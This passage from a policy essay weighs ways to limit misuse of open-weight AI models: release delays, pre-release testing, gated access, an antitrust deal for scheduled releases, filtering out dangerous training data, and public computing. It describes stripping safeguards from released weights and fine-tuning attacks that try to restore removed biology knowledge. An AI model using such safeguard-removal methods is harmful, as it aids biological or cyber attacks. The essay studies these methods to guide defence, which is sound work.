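Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET and a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that falling costs will defeat attempts to keep dangerous AI abilities scarce. She says society should instead prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. Developers could lengthen this buffer by waiting before they publish weights, so the timing of a release could matter even if dangerous abilities always spread in the end.

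Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw in a widely used program, and each month owners repair half of the remaining exposed machines. A two-week delay before an equal open model appears would protect 29% of machines, and a four-month delay would protect 94%. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites AI Security Institute estimates that, for hacking tasks, open models were six to ten months behind closed ones in 2025 and four to seven months behind in 2026. At the short end of those ranges, a six-month gap would leave 1.6% of machines exposed when the open model arrives, and a four-month gap would leave 6.3%.

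A delay helps only if defenders can use the better model in the meantime. In July, Hugging Face's staff fell back on the open-weight GLM-5.2 because safeguards on the leading closed models blocked their requests for help, according to the Manhattan Institute. A House bill would require AI companies to give developers of critical open-source software access to models that can find and repair flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports. That seems a better use of the time than letting each company pick its favourite partners. But if one machine in ten never receives updates, those machines will stay vulnerable however long the delay is.

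Delaying release helps less against biological attacks. Several months may be enough to get more DNA suppliers to check their orders, but not to stockpile masks or improve the air in most buildings. When the delay ends, anyone who wants to kill will be able to get the model. The shortest delay also sets the limit for everyone, so if four laboratories hold back equally dangerous models for six months and a fifth publishes after two weeks, there are only two weeks to prepare.

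Delaying release also gives the developer power. During the delay, it has the best model to itself or shares it with partners it picks, and holders of open weights fall further behind. A regulator could choose the partners instead, but it would then decide which companies and agencies got the strongest AI first.

### Testing before release

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei asked for compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and startups. He admits that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government, and thinks an agreement might be possible because the US and China both want to prevent biological attacks.

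Testers of open-weight models would have to measure what a model can do, not how often it refuses, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. OpenAI did this before publishing its open model gpt-oss in 2025. It trained a version to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and decided that the model wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than others already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this standard shifts as new models are released and that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

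A standard that compares each release with the last can allow the accepted level of danger to rise without anyone deciding to raise it. If each release may be 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger can grow by 63% over ten releases even if every developer follows the rule. A fixed limit would prevent this, but it would also forbid an American company from publishing a model when an equally dangerous Chinese one was already available to download. That would protect nobody until China applied the same limit.

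Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter conditions for stronger models, and think some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. A verified hospital would get most of a holder's powers, including the power to alter its model or keep it unchanged. But suppose 500 institutions have the weights, and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of leaking them through theft or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is 39% in the first year and 92% over five years. After a leak, the result is the same as ordinary open weights, except that unverified users still can't get a copy legally.

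Tests deal with the most dangerous releases if the testers know what to look for. They do little about inequality of computing power, and testers can't anticipate every later improvement like the one in *s1*. Whoever sets the pass mark also gains a lot of power. A government could fail a model because it embarrassed the president, or pass a friendly company's model and delay its rival's. Such abuse would be harder if several independent bodies ran tests and published their reasons. The audit bill described in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports. A related draft would give CAISI, the government's own testing centre, $300 million over three years. If CAISI and an independent auditor disagreed, a developer could more easily challenge a decision.

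### An exchange with the closed laboratories

None of this gives developers a reason to publish, but the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes an incentive for American laboratories. The laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against distillation, theft and other security threats. Under the proposal, Congress could grant this protection to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

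A schedule would make the supply of open weights depend less on developers' changing plans. A university that knew it would get a new model every year could plan around it. The supply would also depend less on China. Hedlin (2026) likewise argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that safer American open models should become a national priority, because otherwise the world will build on Chinese ones.

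The Manhattan Institute says that an open American model has to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. It concedes that the range of such models may be narrow. There could be none at all. If the best Chinese open model is four months behind the frontier, an American one would have to be less than four months behind to win users, and its developer would be giving away abilities similar to those it still charged a premium for. If that Chinese model were too dangerous to pass the safety evaluation, anything better at the same tasks would fail too. American laboratories might then meet their commitment with small models that few people wanted.

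Letting companies legally discuss how to stop distillation carries a risk, because they could more easily slow down rivals who learn from their models. That learning is one of the things that keeps any leader from getting too far ahead. The exchange would protect wide possession only if the releases gave outsiders more than the cooperation took away. The evaluators would have power over what reached the public. The laboratories would get part of what they wanted as soon as the law passed, while the public would have to wait for each release.

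### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

A developer could also publish a model that never learned the most dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some, they first filtered out documents about subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models scored about as well as the others on general tests but close to chance on questions about dangerous biology.

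The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million word fragments of relevant text, enough to fill over 2,000 novels. That is more than ten times as much training as models had resisted under earlier methods, which changed a model after it was trained. This is encouraging because an attacker who has to collect and use that much specialised text does much of the work that the model was supposed to save.

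Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information that someone gave them, so a trained biologist who already had the right papers could still ask for help understanding them. Filtering therefore hinders novices more than experts. It is also uncertain whether a model 400 times as large, such as K3, could work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned.

The method looks much less promising for hacking than for biology. In biology, a developer can leave out a fairly small specialised field and still produce a model that helps most doctors. Repairing programs requires knowledge of how they fail, so removing that knowledge from a model would hurt defenders as well as attackers.

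Amodei also mentions modular training and cites work by Anthropic and the AI research company AE Studio, but gives no results. Modular training aims to store different kinds of knowledge in different parts of the network, so that the developer can remove one part before publishing the weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They set aside some of a model's weights for biology, so that training on text labelled as biology changed only those weights, and then deleted them. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after an earlier method of making models forget. The model had only 254 million weights, and K3 is about 11,000 times as large, so the result may not hold for a frontier model.

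If the method works on large models, a company could train once, publish the version without the dangerous part and keep the complete one for vetted laboratories. Vaccine researchers could still use the complete model. But the company would hold abilities that nobody else had, and a thief would need to steal only one complete copy to get them.

Someone also has to decide which training data is too dangerous to include. A filter that removes papers on viruses could as easily remove accounts of a massacre that a government denies. People using the published weights might not know what was missing, especially if the developer kept its training data secret. Outside experts could check the list of excluded subjects without publishing the documents, which would make political omissions harder to hide.

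### Public computing power

Even with safer weights, most people cannot run a large model themselves. A government could rent or build machines and let universities, small companies and local councils use them. The main American proposal is the CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This programme offers researchers computing power and data. The House science committee has passed the bill, according to its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

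In 2023 a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years. At $32,000 each, that would buy about 81,000 H200s if none of it went on buildings, electricity or staff. Researchers could run thousands of copies of K3 and train respectable models of their own. But Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, roughly thirty times as much in a sixth of the time. Public computing on this scale would help people study, alter and check models without coming close to matching the largest companies' capacity.

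Public computing would not stop someone from using a private copy of a model for an attack, though the operator could refuse to run the attack on public machines. The agency that allocates computing time would gain influence over research, and a hostile government could deny critics access. Users could protect themselves if the machines ran open-weight models and belonged to many independent bodies, such as universities and state governments. A researcher who lost access at one could then take her modified copy of the model to another.
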